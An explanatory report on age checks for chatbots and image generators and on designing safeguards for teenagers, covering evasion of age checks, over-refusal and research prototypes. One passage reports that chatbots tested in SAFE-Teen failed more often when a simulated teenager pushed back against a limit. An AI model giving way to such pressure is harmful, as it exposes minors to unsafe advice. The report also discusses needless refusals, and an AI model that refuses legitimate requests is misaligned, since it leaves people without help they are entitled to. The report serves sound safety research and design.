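ChatGPT's teenage version protects only the users OpenAI has placed in it, so its value depends on the age check. Australia requires age checks for social media, and Britain requires them for pornography. Regulators in both countries have published figures on how well the checks work and how people avoid them. Few of these figures concern AI generators, but the methods of checking age are largely the same.

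### Five ways to find out a user's age

The simplest age check is to ask users for their birth date. This collects very little data, but a 12-year-old can enter a false year as easily as a 17-year-old can. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), which the British communications regulator prepared for Parliament, rules out stated age as a way to meet the legal standard of "highly effective" checks.

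A document check compares a passport or driving licence with a live selfie. If the document is genuine and belongs to the user, the result is correct to the day. Mistakes come from forged or borrowed documents, and adults without a document cannot pass. The check also needs the most sensitive data, including a name, a birth date and a picture of the face. Banks, credit card companies and mobile phone operators can instead confirm from their own records that a customer is an adult.

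Face estimation software guesses an age from a selfie or a short video. It doesn't need the user's name, and some services analyse the picture on the user's phone without sending it anywhere. People used this method for 68% of the checks they completed in late 2025 on the pornography sites Ofcom studied. The software has difficulty distinguishing a 17-year-old from a young adult.

Predicting age from behaviour, as ChatGPT does, requires a record of use, so it is weak for new accounts. It is probably also weak near 18, because people's habits don't change on their birthday. Ofcom compared the number of users that four social media services treated as children with its own estimates of how many children used them. Some services' figures were consistently lower than Ofcom's. Part of the gap may come from children who browse without logging in, but Ofcom concluded that some services may have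 missed a significant proportion of their child users.

The remaining method relies on the phone or app store. A parent enters a child's birth date when setting up the phone, and the system sends each app the user's age band. A California law will require operating systems to provide such a signal from January 2027. The app never receives an identity document or a face image, and the age band updates on the correct day if the birth date is correct. If the child set up the phone alone with a false date, or uses a parent's old phone, every app receives the same wrong age band.

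### Why face estimates need a margin

Before its social media limit began, Australia commissioned the Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, to run a trial of these methods. According to the Australian Government, the trial covered more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors. The company's main report, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), concluded that Australia could check ages "privately, efficiently and effectively", though no single method suited every service.

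The trial's findings on estimating age from faces were more cautious. According to Biometric Update, a trade publication, the trial described a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where the software's estimates are least certain. The hardest task is telling someone aged 17.8 from someone aged 18.2.

The usual remedy is a challenge age set above 18. The service asks anyone whose face is estimated to be younger than that for other evidence of age, much as a shop asks anyone who looks under 25 for proof. A simple model can illustrate the drawbacks. It assumes that the software's estimates are right on average and that its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years.

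| Pass mark | 17-year-olds who pass as adults | 20-year-olds who need another check |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 37% | 25% |
| 21 | 9% | 63% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 95% |

With no margin, more than a third of people who have just turned 17 would get in. A pass mark of 25 would stop nearly all of them, but almost every 20-year-old would then have to prove their age in another way.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, measures such errors on photographs of people whose ages it knows. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes the programme, which NIST updates as companies submit new software. In the update of 15 May 2025, the best software wrongly passed 1.7% (give or take one percentage point) of people close to 17 in a test with a pass mark of 25, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic,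 accuracy gains*. That is about four times the share in the simple model, so real software makes large errors more often than the bell curve implies.

Ofcom found that four of the five social media services that asked for a face scan before showing adult content set no challenge age above 18, and neither did several dating apps. In December 2025, 12% of British 15- to 17-year-olds visited at least one of the three most popular dating apps, the same share as in May, before the new child safety duties began. This suggests that a weak face check does little to keep out older teenagers, though the December figure is based on only 118 teenagers and the apps have since started to set challenge ages.

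### The errors in a million accounts

Even a fairly accurate check misplaces many people when a service is large. Take a chatbot with a million accounts, of which 10% belong to teenagers under 18, and a check that catches 90% of the teenagers and clears 95% of the adults:

- Of 100,000 teenagers, 90,000 go into the teenage version and 10,000 stay in the adult one.
- Of 900,000 adults, 855,000 stay in the adult version and 45,000 go into the teenage one.

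The check is right about 94.5% of the accounts, yet a third of the 135,000 people in the teenage version are adults. That proportion depends heavily on how many teenagers use the service. The same check gives these results at other shares:

| Share of accounts under 18 | Teenagers missed | Adults in the teenage version | Adults as a share of that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 49,000 | 73% |
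| 10% | 10,000 | 45,000 | 33% |
| 25% | 25,000 | 37,500 | 14% |

Providers of general chatbots have reason to expect many young users. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) puts use among adults lower, at two thirds.

A company can miss fewer teenagers by treating users whose age is uncertain as under 18, as OpenAI says it does. If this raised the share of teenagers caught to 97% but lowered the share of adults cleared to 85%, the check would miss 3,000 teenagers and put 135,000 adults in the teenage version, three times as many as before.

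Offering a second check is a cheaper way to help those adults. If 80% of the original 45,000 prove their age, 9,000 remain. If 18,000 teenagers also take a face scan and 1.7% pass, about 300 more get into the adult version. Based on Ofcom's figures, a check typically costs about six pence, so these 54,000 checks would cost a little over £3,000, though document checks for young adults would add to this. The second check doesn't catch the 10,000 teenagers missed at the start, because the company never asks them for proof.

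An age check sorts users by age, but it does not change what a 15-year-old does next. In the photo request, a perfect check would put the teenager in the teenage version, but the friends would still be waiting for the picture.

### Australia's limit at 16

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. The regulator, eSafety, considered that the rule covered ten platforms, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube.

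Companies removed 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026). Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so the total must include many second accounts, unused accounts or accounts of people whom the platforms wrongly judged to be under 16. Digital Watch's *Australia reviews compliance with under-16 social media age ban* reports that companies blocked more than 300,000 further accounts by March 2026, but that the regulator found serious compliance failures at five platforms.

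A survey of children is a better measure than a count of accounts. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, about social media before the limit began and about three months after.

| | Nov–Dec 2025 | Mar–Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
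| Children who agreed that most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parents unaware of their child's recent use | 23.3% | 33.3% |

The number of children with accounts fell by about a fifth, but use fell much less, since children can watch some platforms without an account or on someone else's. Because the survey had no comparison group, it can't show how much of the change the law caused. The children were a few months older by the second survey, which would normally raise the number with accounts, so the fall may slightly understate the law's effect.

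The main reason children gave for still having an account was that the platform had not asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Some had listed their age as 16 or over (37.1%), and 18.2% said the platform had estimated their age wrongly. Fewer used VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country. The Australian results therefore reflect platforms not checking ages more than checks failing.

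Where platforms did scan faces, the results were poor. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey in which 31% of children had undergone a face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. This is plausible because face scans are less reliable near the age limit, and most teenagers are within two or three years of 16.

The drop in the share of children who think that most of their peers use social media may matter more in the long run. In the laboratory experiments, what teenagers believed their peers did had a stronger effect than the peers' presence. A limit on a whole age group could weaken the belief that most peers use social media in a way that a setting on one child's account cannot. Australia's government has likened the limit to a minimum drinking age, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban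 after study shows most teens still online* (2026).

The survey found no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots (Holt, 2026, *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*), so it gives no sign that they replaced social media with chatbots.

### Chatbots that must check age, and one that shut teenagers out

Australia also regulates chatbots under separate industry codes, which eSafety registered in September 2025. Since 9 March 2026, the codes have required AI chatbots that can produce pornography, or material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating, to check a user's age before providing it. Companies that break the codes risk penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes cover what under-18s might see or read.

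Character.AI, an American service on which users talk to invented characters, went further than the codes require. In October 2025, after families sued over harm to their children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. Teenagers could still use other features, such as making stories and videos with characters. To enforce the rule, the company combined its own age prediction model with outside tools, including Persona, which OpenAI also uses.

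Excluding teenagers suits a product whose main risk is the conversation itself, because no filter can remove that risk and leave the product intact. It also makes age-check errors more serious. In the example of a million accounts, 45,000 adults would lose the service instead of getting a more cautious version, and the 10,000 missed teenagers would get the full adult product.

Excluding teenagers from a service increases the reward for lying about their age. Teenagers using ChatGPT's teenage version can still get help with homework and most other things, but those whom Character.AI has excluded from chat can only get it back by passing as adults. Character.AI has not published how many teenagers did so or moved to another companion app.

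### Britain's checks on pornography

Britain's child safety duties took effect on 25 July 2025. Pornography sites have to use highly effective age checks to keep children out, and social media services have to do the same for pornographic, suicide, self-harm and eating disorder content if they allow it. Between July and December 2025, people completed more than 69 million age checks on 32 services that Ofcom studied, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. By June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had checks, 10 blocked British visitors, and 26 did neither.

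Ofcom tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds. In a month, 8% of them visited a pornography site. Half of those children visited only sites with age checks, and 87% of all the visits lasted less than 30 seconds. This suggests that age checks stop many children from entering the sites.

Other children kept looking for pornography. Half of those who visited pornography sites, or about 4% of the panel, reached at least one where it was openly available. One 14-year-old boy visited only Pornhub in the first phase of the research, before the checks, and 25 different sites in the second. Many of the children used a search engine to find these sites. In Ofcom's tests, a third of the first-page Google results for general pornography searches led to sites without protection, as did more than half of Bing's.

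Results for social media are less encouraging. Before the duties began, 70% of 11- to 17-year-olds remembered seeing harmful content in the previous four weeks, and afterwards 73% did. Age checks on social media depend on the service also recognising harmful posts and keeping them out of children's feeds.

Ofcom has continued to enforce the rules since its July report. In early September, Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. Later that month, Ofcom (2026) opened an investigation into whether Pornhub was doing enough to keep children out.

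### VPNs and the sites that do not check

The number of people in Britain using a VPN app each day rose from about 1.2 million before the checks to about 2.2 million, and Ofcom describes the increase as sustained. These estimates do not separate children from adults. In a March 2026 survey, a quarter of 11- to 17-year-olds had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% said they had done so to reach content or features meant for older people, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

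Moving to another site takes even less effort than using a VPN. Estimated daily visits to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. But Ofcom followed 17 sites without checks, and 10 of them gained visitors. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000.

Research on age-verification laws in US states found the same pattern earlier. In *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, Lang, Listyg and colleagues used Google search data to compare each state that had passed such a law with a weighted mix of states that had not, which served as an estimate of what would have happened without the law. Three months after a law, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by 48% and searches for VPNs by 24%.

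The percentages for the two sites do not cancel out, because the compliant site started with more searches. The researchers thought that overall demand had probably fallen. Search data also cover all ages, and someone may search for a site without visiting it. Two later American studies that Ofcom cites measured visits and also found people moving to sites without age checks.

### Age checks on nudify sites

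In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, the company behind the nudify site Undress.cc, £50,000 for failing to check ages. The site stopped serving British visitors. The same month, eSafety announced that the operator of several popular nudify services had withdrawn them from Australia after an official warning.

For tools that make fake nudes, withdrawal from a country is a much better result than a working age check, which does nothing for the person in the photo. The British government said in December 2025 that it would ban these tools for users of all ages. If a tool withdraws by blocking a country's visitors, people there can still reach it through a VPN.

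### The arguments for checking age

Without age checks, a company has to apply the same rules to everyone, which would either frustrate adults or expose 13-year-olds to harm. For the dare request, a chatbot might describe the dangers to anyone but discuss a legal stunt in more detail with an adult, which it can do only if it can tell adults from teenagers. Critics can argue that a company could be careful with everybody, and for fake nudes that is the right policy. The case for age checks depends on how much the responses adults should get differ from those teenagers should get.

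Supporters can also point to the short visits in the British tracking study. Many teenagers are curious but not determined, and a check that takes effort to get around may be enough to turn them away. But this evidence comes from children aged 14 and under looking for pornography, mostly alone, and a 16-year-old whose friends are waiting for a picture has more reason to persist.

### Privacy, exclusion, evasion and displacement

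The privacy objection is that a company has to examine everyone to find the minority of users who are under 18. A breach at a contractor for the chat service Discord may have exposed about 70,000 photos of identity documents that users had sent to appeal age decisions. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, says the Australian trial's own evidence contradicted its favourable claims about the technology. The group's chair resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025.

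Companies can reduce the risk considerably by analysing faces on the user's phone, deleting the data immediately, or having an outside firm return only a pass or fail. Discord's breach shows why the appeals process needs as much care as the check. Predicting age from behaviour means most people don't have to submit documents, but users can't easily see what the system infers about them.

Age checks also exclude adults who look young or lack documents. NIST's May 2025 update found that accuracy differed less between demographic groups in newer software, but differences remained. Services can address this by offering several ways to check age and a quick appeal, but many in Ofcom's study had no appeals process, and only six could say how many appeals had succeeded. Keeping the teenage version useful protects these adults better, because anyone wrongly placed in it loses little while waiting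 for an appeal.

Evasion seems less common than public debate suggests. In an Ofcom survey, 16% of 13- to 17-year-olds said they knew how to get round a strict age check, and 5% said they had done so in the past year. A trade association for age-check companies told Ofcom that tricks such as showing the camera a video game character succeed mostly when a service has weakened its safeguards. But better software cannot stop a parent or older sibling from passing the check for a child. One adult account can also give a whole group of friends access, so individual evasion rates understate the problem.

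Displacement is a harder problem, because a stricter check on one service makes the alternatives more attractive. The fall in British traffic suggests that many people do not switch to another service, and regulators can pursue the sites that gain visitors. Ofcom is also asking what search engines and app stores should do. A teenager who leaves a generator may end up using a nudify app, so the generator's maker should keep restrictions few enough that most teenagers have no reason to leave.

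## Two requests worked through a combined design

Every age check lets some teenagers into the adult version of a generator, so a safeguard should depend on age only where misjudging a user's age does limited harm. In the two requests considered here, one 15-year-old asks an image generator to undress a classmate in a photo while friends wait, and another asks a chatbot how to carry out a dangerous stunt for a dare. Age should matter much less for the photo request than for the dare request.

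### Which rules should apply at every age

Fulfilling the photo request would harm the classmate equally whether the user is 15 or 40. The dare request usually puts the user at risk, and adults may legally take some risks that a 15-year-old should not. A reasonable design would apply one rule to all ages when the victim is someone else, and vary the rule by age when the risk falls mainly on the user.

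The block on sexualised images of real people who have not consented therefore belongs in every version of the product. It also stops adults from generating sexual images of themselves, which seems acceptable until someone builds a reliable way for them to prove consent.

Of the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues collected, 447 involved sexualisation or sexual exploitation. They coded deliberate misuse as the main failure in only 100 of those 447, and conclude that controls on misuse alone would miss most of them. They call these codes provisional because the coders agreed only moderately.

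If the block applied only to under-18s and the age check missed one teenager in ten, those teenagers and every adult could make the picture. If the block applies to everyone, a wrong guess about age changes only what the user sees after the refusal.

Jiao and colleagues go further and recommend that generators switch off realistic editing of real people by default for minors. That would reduce the damage when a filter misses a harmful request. It would also stop a teenager from putting a friend on a football magazine cover, and harmless jokes like that may keep a group from opening a nudify app. A compromise would be to leave editing on and turn it off after a second harmful attempt. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches.

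### The photo request, from refusal to retry

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) sorts replies to doubtful requests into five types: direct refusal, refusal with an explanation, redirection, partial compliance and full compliance. Only the first three are acceptable here, and a good reply would combine an explained refusal with redirection. It would say that the generator refuses this for everyone, explain briefly that the picture would harm a real person, and offer a harmless edit of the same photo.

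The reply could also include a line the teenager can send to the group chat, such as "it won't do it". This lets the teenager back out and blame the tool, which matters if the pressure comes from wanting friends' approval.

The message should not imply guilt, since a girl trying to get rid of a fake nude of herself may use similar words. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, lists two services for children who appear in sexual images: Report Remove in Britain and Take It Down, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. A link to the right one is easy to add, so every refusal could include it.

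The teenager may then try again with softer wording, another photo or a new conversation. The best recent evidence on this kind of persistence comes from text chatbots. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 chatbots in 32,555 conversations about mental health, risky behaviour and relationships, with a language model playing the teenager. When a chatbot set a limit, they made several copies of the conversation and continued each with a different reaction from the simulated teenager.

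Chatbots failed more often when the simulated teenager pushed back against a limit than when the teenager accepted it. Failure rates rose by 11.9 percentage points on help with substance misuse and by 9.7 on medication advice. Adding an instruction that the user was aged 13 to 17 reduced these increases to 4.0 and 7.7 points. The experiment did not cover image filters, but its results are a reason not to let the model decide during the conversation how to handle a second attempt.

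A fixed rule outside the conversation could handle retries instead. The design in the table varies the response by age but keeps the refusal the same.

| | User treated as a teenager | User treated as an adult |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | Refusal, short reason, harmless edit, link to help | Refusal, legal warning, link to help |
| Second attempt | No image tools for a day; notice to a linked parent after human review | No access to the account for a day |
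| Further attempts | Longer loss of image tools, referral to a support service for teenagers | Closure of the account |

The first refusal message would include a warning about the notice for teenagers with linked accounts. Human reviewers would have to catch any "attempt" that was really a request for help. The law may also require a report to the authorities, whatever the user's age.

Smaller companies that build on OpenAI's models need a way to link each user's attempts. In its guide, OpenAI advises them to give each user a stable identifier, scrambled to hide their name or email address, and to send it with every request. It also recommends friction and rate limits for repeated misuse.

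The system would refuse to make the image even if it misjudged the user's age. A 15-year-old mistaken for an adult would get the response in the stricter column, and the system would not notify a parent. A 20-year-old mistaken for a teenager would lose image tools for a day but keep the text chat.

### The dare request and five ways to answer it

Suppose the 15-year-old asks how to jump off a particular road bridge into the river. They might be curious, writing an essay about risk, standing on the bridge with friends waiting, or suicidal. Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, showed practitioners a conversation in which a young person mentioned failing a test and asked where to find high bridges. One practitioner was alarmed that a chatbot had supplied locations.

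*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two scales for grading chatbot conversations that suit this kind of request. One classes the user's intent as harmless, unclear or malicious, and the intent behind the bridge question is unclear. The other rates the reply from 1 for an outright refusal to 4 for a full, detailed answer. A reply that teaches the user about safety without answering directly scores 2, and one that partly answers or offers an alternative scores 3. The aim for the bridge question would be a 2 or a 3.

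The table compares five possible responses and the cost of guessing wrong.

| Response | If the asker is curious, writing an essay or worried about a friend | If the asker is about to jump | If the age is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Gets nothing useful | Goes ahead knowing no more about the danger | An adult loses lawful information |
| Rewritten answer | Loses some detail | May still jump, but has read about the danger | An adult gets a vaguer answer |
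| Question first | Needs an extra step | Can lie, or joke for the friends | Little, unless the question is about age |
| Pause | A friend in an emergency gets no help | Can jump before the pause ends | An adult loses the service |
| Parent alert | The family gets a false alarm | The alert probably comes too late | A teenager treated as an adult triggers no alert |

Refusing a request can do harm that is easy to miss. Cha and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with young people, and showed them chatbot replies to invented messages from young people in trouble. One interviewee thought that a flat refusal could teach a lonely teenager not to seek help again. Two others objected that refusals were dismissive or left the young person with no follow-up. The researchers left out young people who were deliberately testing the chatbot's limits, so the interviews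 do not apply to someone who keeps asking for a fake nude.

Most of the practitioners wanted chatbots to ask about the situation before giving advice. The mental health professionals and chatbot users in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) also wanted chatbots to ask a clarifying question before refusing. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes sample instructions to ask one question if the answer would change what is safe, and otherwise to answer or refuse immediately. As its title indicates, such instructions mainly change how readily a model refuses, and improve less how well it tells dangerous requests from harmless ones.

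Asking a question also fails if the answer "it's for an essay" unlocks the instructions, because teenagers will soon learn to give that answer whether or not it's true. The generator should use the answer only to choose between replies that are all safe to give.

For the bridge request, the chatbot could skip the question at first and cover the main possibilities in one short reply. It would begin with what to do if someone is already hurt or in the water, then explain why such jumps kill people, which an essay also needs, and suggest a way to back out in front of friends. It would leave out anything that helps someone carry out the jump. If there are signs of distress, such as the failed test, the chatbot should ask directly whether the user is thinking of suicide and point to crisis support.

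One practitioner suggested handling age the same way, by stating what is available at each age so that the chatbot doesn't have to ask the user's age. For adults, the reply could add detail about supervised and lawful jumps. A company could phase in this detail with age, as licensing rules phase in privileges for new drivers. A mistake about age would then do little harm, because even the fullest version contains no instructions for jumping off the bridge.

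The chatbot's instructions should also list these steps. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine chatbots saved before replying. When the reasoning mentioned a risk but left out any required action, 58% of replies failed, compared with 14% when it included them all. Telling a model to be careful with teenagers is therefore unlikely to be enough. Developers can start from OpenAI's March 2026 policy on dangerous activities and challenges, although OpenAI describes its teen policies as a starting point and not a guarantee of safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026).

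### CR4T: rewriting the answer

Two research prototypes automate parts of this design. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. A small classifier first assigns the user's message to one of five subjects, such as self-harm or risky and illegal behaviour. Two detectors then check whether the answer is unsafe or a refusal. If it is neither, the user sees it unchanged. Otherwise a language model rewrites it under rules for that subject. For risky behaviour, the model must remove guidance on the act and add its dangers and a safer alternative.

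The researchers tested CR4T on four openly available models with 513 prompts, mostly from two existing collections of child-safety questions. Of the 2,052 answers, 262 needed rewriting, and CR4T turned 177 (68%) of those into safe answers that did not count as refusals. Unsafe answers fell from 25 to 8. Rewriting only the problem answers worked better than rewriting every answer, which made two of the models refuse more often.

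Risky and illegal behaviour, the subject that includes dares, had the lowest success rate, at 62%. Results also varied widely by model, from 34% for Meta's Llama to 96% for Alibaba's Qwen. The classifier chose the right subject about 85% of the time, so roughly one message in seven would get the wrong rules.

About nine in ten of the answers CR4T rewrote were refusals. Repairing refusals suits the dare request, but refusing the photo request is correct, so a company would have to exempt such refusals or use CR4T only to improve their wording.

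### SaplingGuard: a profile that changes with the conversation

*SaplingGuard* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) acts earlier, on the user's message before the chatbot answers it. It divides the work among three language-model agents. The first keeps a profile of the teenager, including age, school results, family situation, susceptibility to friends' influence and current mood, and updates it at each turn. The second uses the message and the profile to find which of 36 written risk rules might apply, then selects those that do. The third rewrites a risky message into a safer one and adds guidance for the chatbot.

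The test used 276 three-turn conversations that begin innocently, introduce a harmful idea and then ask the chatbot to endorse it. The researchers ran them with ten invented teenage profiles on nine chatbot models, and another language model scored the answers. SaplingGuard reduced harmful answers from 17.1% to 5.3% on average. The reduction was largest in the third turn, when 23.2% of answers were harmful without SaplingGuard and 5.2% were harmful with it.

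The profile did little to reduce harmful answers. In a test on one model, removing it raised the share of harmful answers only from 5.27% to 6.64%, while removing the agent that decides which risks apply raised it to 9.43%. A simpler version, which placed a fixed safety text before the user's message instead of rewriting it, had a lower share of harmful answers (4.46%) than the full system, but also gave fewer of the most constructive answers.

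A gain of 1.4 points is a weak reason to keep a record of a teenager's family and moods. The profile also records friends' influence only as low, medium or high, not whether friends are watching. For the dare request, a company could keep the step that checks the whole conversation for risks and drop the lasting profile. It would first need to know how often SaplingGuard worsens the response to a harmless request, which Tan and colleagues did not measure.

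### Simulated teenagers and real ones

No real teenager used either system. CR4T's prompts were written for safety tests, and SaplingGuard's conversations and profiles were invented. In the SAFE-Teen experiment, clinicians but no adolescents judged whether the simulated teenagers sounded realistic.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) argues that simulated children let researchers run hostile tests without exposing real children to them. But in some research, simulated users behaved differently from people and knew too much. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports that simulated users often followed security rules too faithfully, and warns against using them to estimate the size of an effect.

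A simulated teenager who is too sensible would accept a refusal that a real one would fight. It also has no friends present, no reputation to protect and no nudify app. The prototypes are useful evidence that software can produce better answers, but they don't show what teenagers do after reading them.

### How much harm is left

A simple formula brings together the two ways in which a safeguard can fail:

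*H* = *N* × *u* + *M* × *e*

Here *N* is the number of harmful requests and *u* is the share the generator does not stop. *M* is the number of users who move to another tool after the generator stops them, and *e* is the share of them who succeed there. *H* is the number of harmful images that still get made.

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 teenagers who each ask for a fake nude, counting retries as part of the same request. All the numbers are invented except the 1%, which is the 0.52% failure rate from OpenAI's test of sexual content, raised to allow for some retries.

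| Design | Not stopped | Stopped users who move | Success elsewhere | Images made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning that users can dismiss | 60% | 10% | 80% | 632 |
| Plain refusal | 1% | 40% | 80% | 327 |
| Refusal with a harmless edit | 1% | 25% | 80% | 208 |
| Refusal with an immediate one-day suspension | 0.5% | 50% | 80% | 403 |
| Refusal with a harmless edit, nudify apps harder to find | 1% | 25% | 40% | 109 |

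In the third row, 10 images come from the generator and 198 from other tools. Once refusals are reliable, nearly all the remaining harm comes from users moving to other tools, so a stricter filter could prevent little of it. In this example the suspension halves the generator's failures, which prevents five images. It would do more harm than good if it raised the share of users who move from 25% to more than about 25.5%. A suspension might instead give the group time to lose interest, which would lower that share.

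The formula counts every image equally, although an image its maker deletes does less harm than one that reaches a whole school. It also leaves out teenagers who go straight to a nudify app.

The formula helps explain why refusing the dare request is a poor choice. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people who ask about the bridge intend to jump, and a chatbot refuses 99 of them. If 80% of those 99 search elsewhere and 90% of their searches succeed, about 72 of the 100 still get the information. Refusing keeps it from about 28 people, some of whom may jump anyway, and turns away up to 900 others who had harmless or protective reasons to ask.

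### A trial with real users

Replacing the invented numbers with real ones would require a trial. A company could randomly assign teenage accounts to different responses at the first flagged photo request. One group would see a plain refusal, another a refusal with a harmless edit, and a third would also lose image tools for a day after a second attempt. The company would keep the full block for all three groups, because no research question justifies letting some users make fake nudes. For dares, the trial could compare the chatbot's current answer with the combined reply and with a reply that asks a question first.

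The trial would need four main measures:

- **Completed harmful requests.** The detector that triggers the safeguard cannot also supply this count, because a reworded request that fools it would vanish from the results. Trained reviewers would need to check a random sample of requests that the detector passed. Some of the images may be illegal to view or keep, so the company would need legal advice and should limit what reviewers see.
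- **Retries.** The company would count further attempts over a day and over a month, including reworded requests and new accounts on the same device.
- **Moves to other tools.** The company cannot observe these directly. It could invite users to answer an anonymous survey, or recruit a panel who agree to have their devices tracked, as Ofcom did with younger children.
- **Harmless requests hindered.** Reviewers would judge a sample of the blocked requests, and the company would compare how often each group gave up on ordinary edits.

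A large company could recruit the samples needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in retries from 30% to 25%, a trial would need about 1,250 flagged users in each group. Detecting a fall in completed images from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 per group. About 150 survey answers per group could distinguish a displacement rate of 40% from one of 25%, but if only one user in 20 replied, the company would have to invite 3,000 per group. Those who replied might also be the ones with the least to hide.

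Friends could compare what they see, which would blur the difference between groups. Assigning each region to a single group would reduce this problem but require many more users.

Parental consent is the hardest ethical question. Asking parents to let their child join a study of fake nudes could reveal what the child tried to do. Cha and colleagues also cite research suggesting that requiring parental consent excludes the young people at highest risk, and that children withhold sensitive information when researchers cannot promise confidentiality. An independent ethics board should decide what teenagers and parents are told about the study, when researchers must break confidentiality to protect someone, and what result would stop the trial early.

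A product trial still could not show whether friends were present, but a laboratory experiment could control this without using any sexual material. Teenagers would come alone or with two friends and edit photos of consenting adult actors. The researchers would offer a choice between a funny edit and a mildly mocking one, and randomly vary whether the editor suggests the kinder edit, imposes a short wait or does neither. If the suggestion worked for teenagers on their own but failed in front of friends, a company would know not to rely on it for the photo request.
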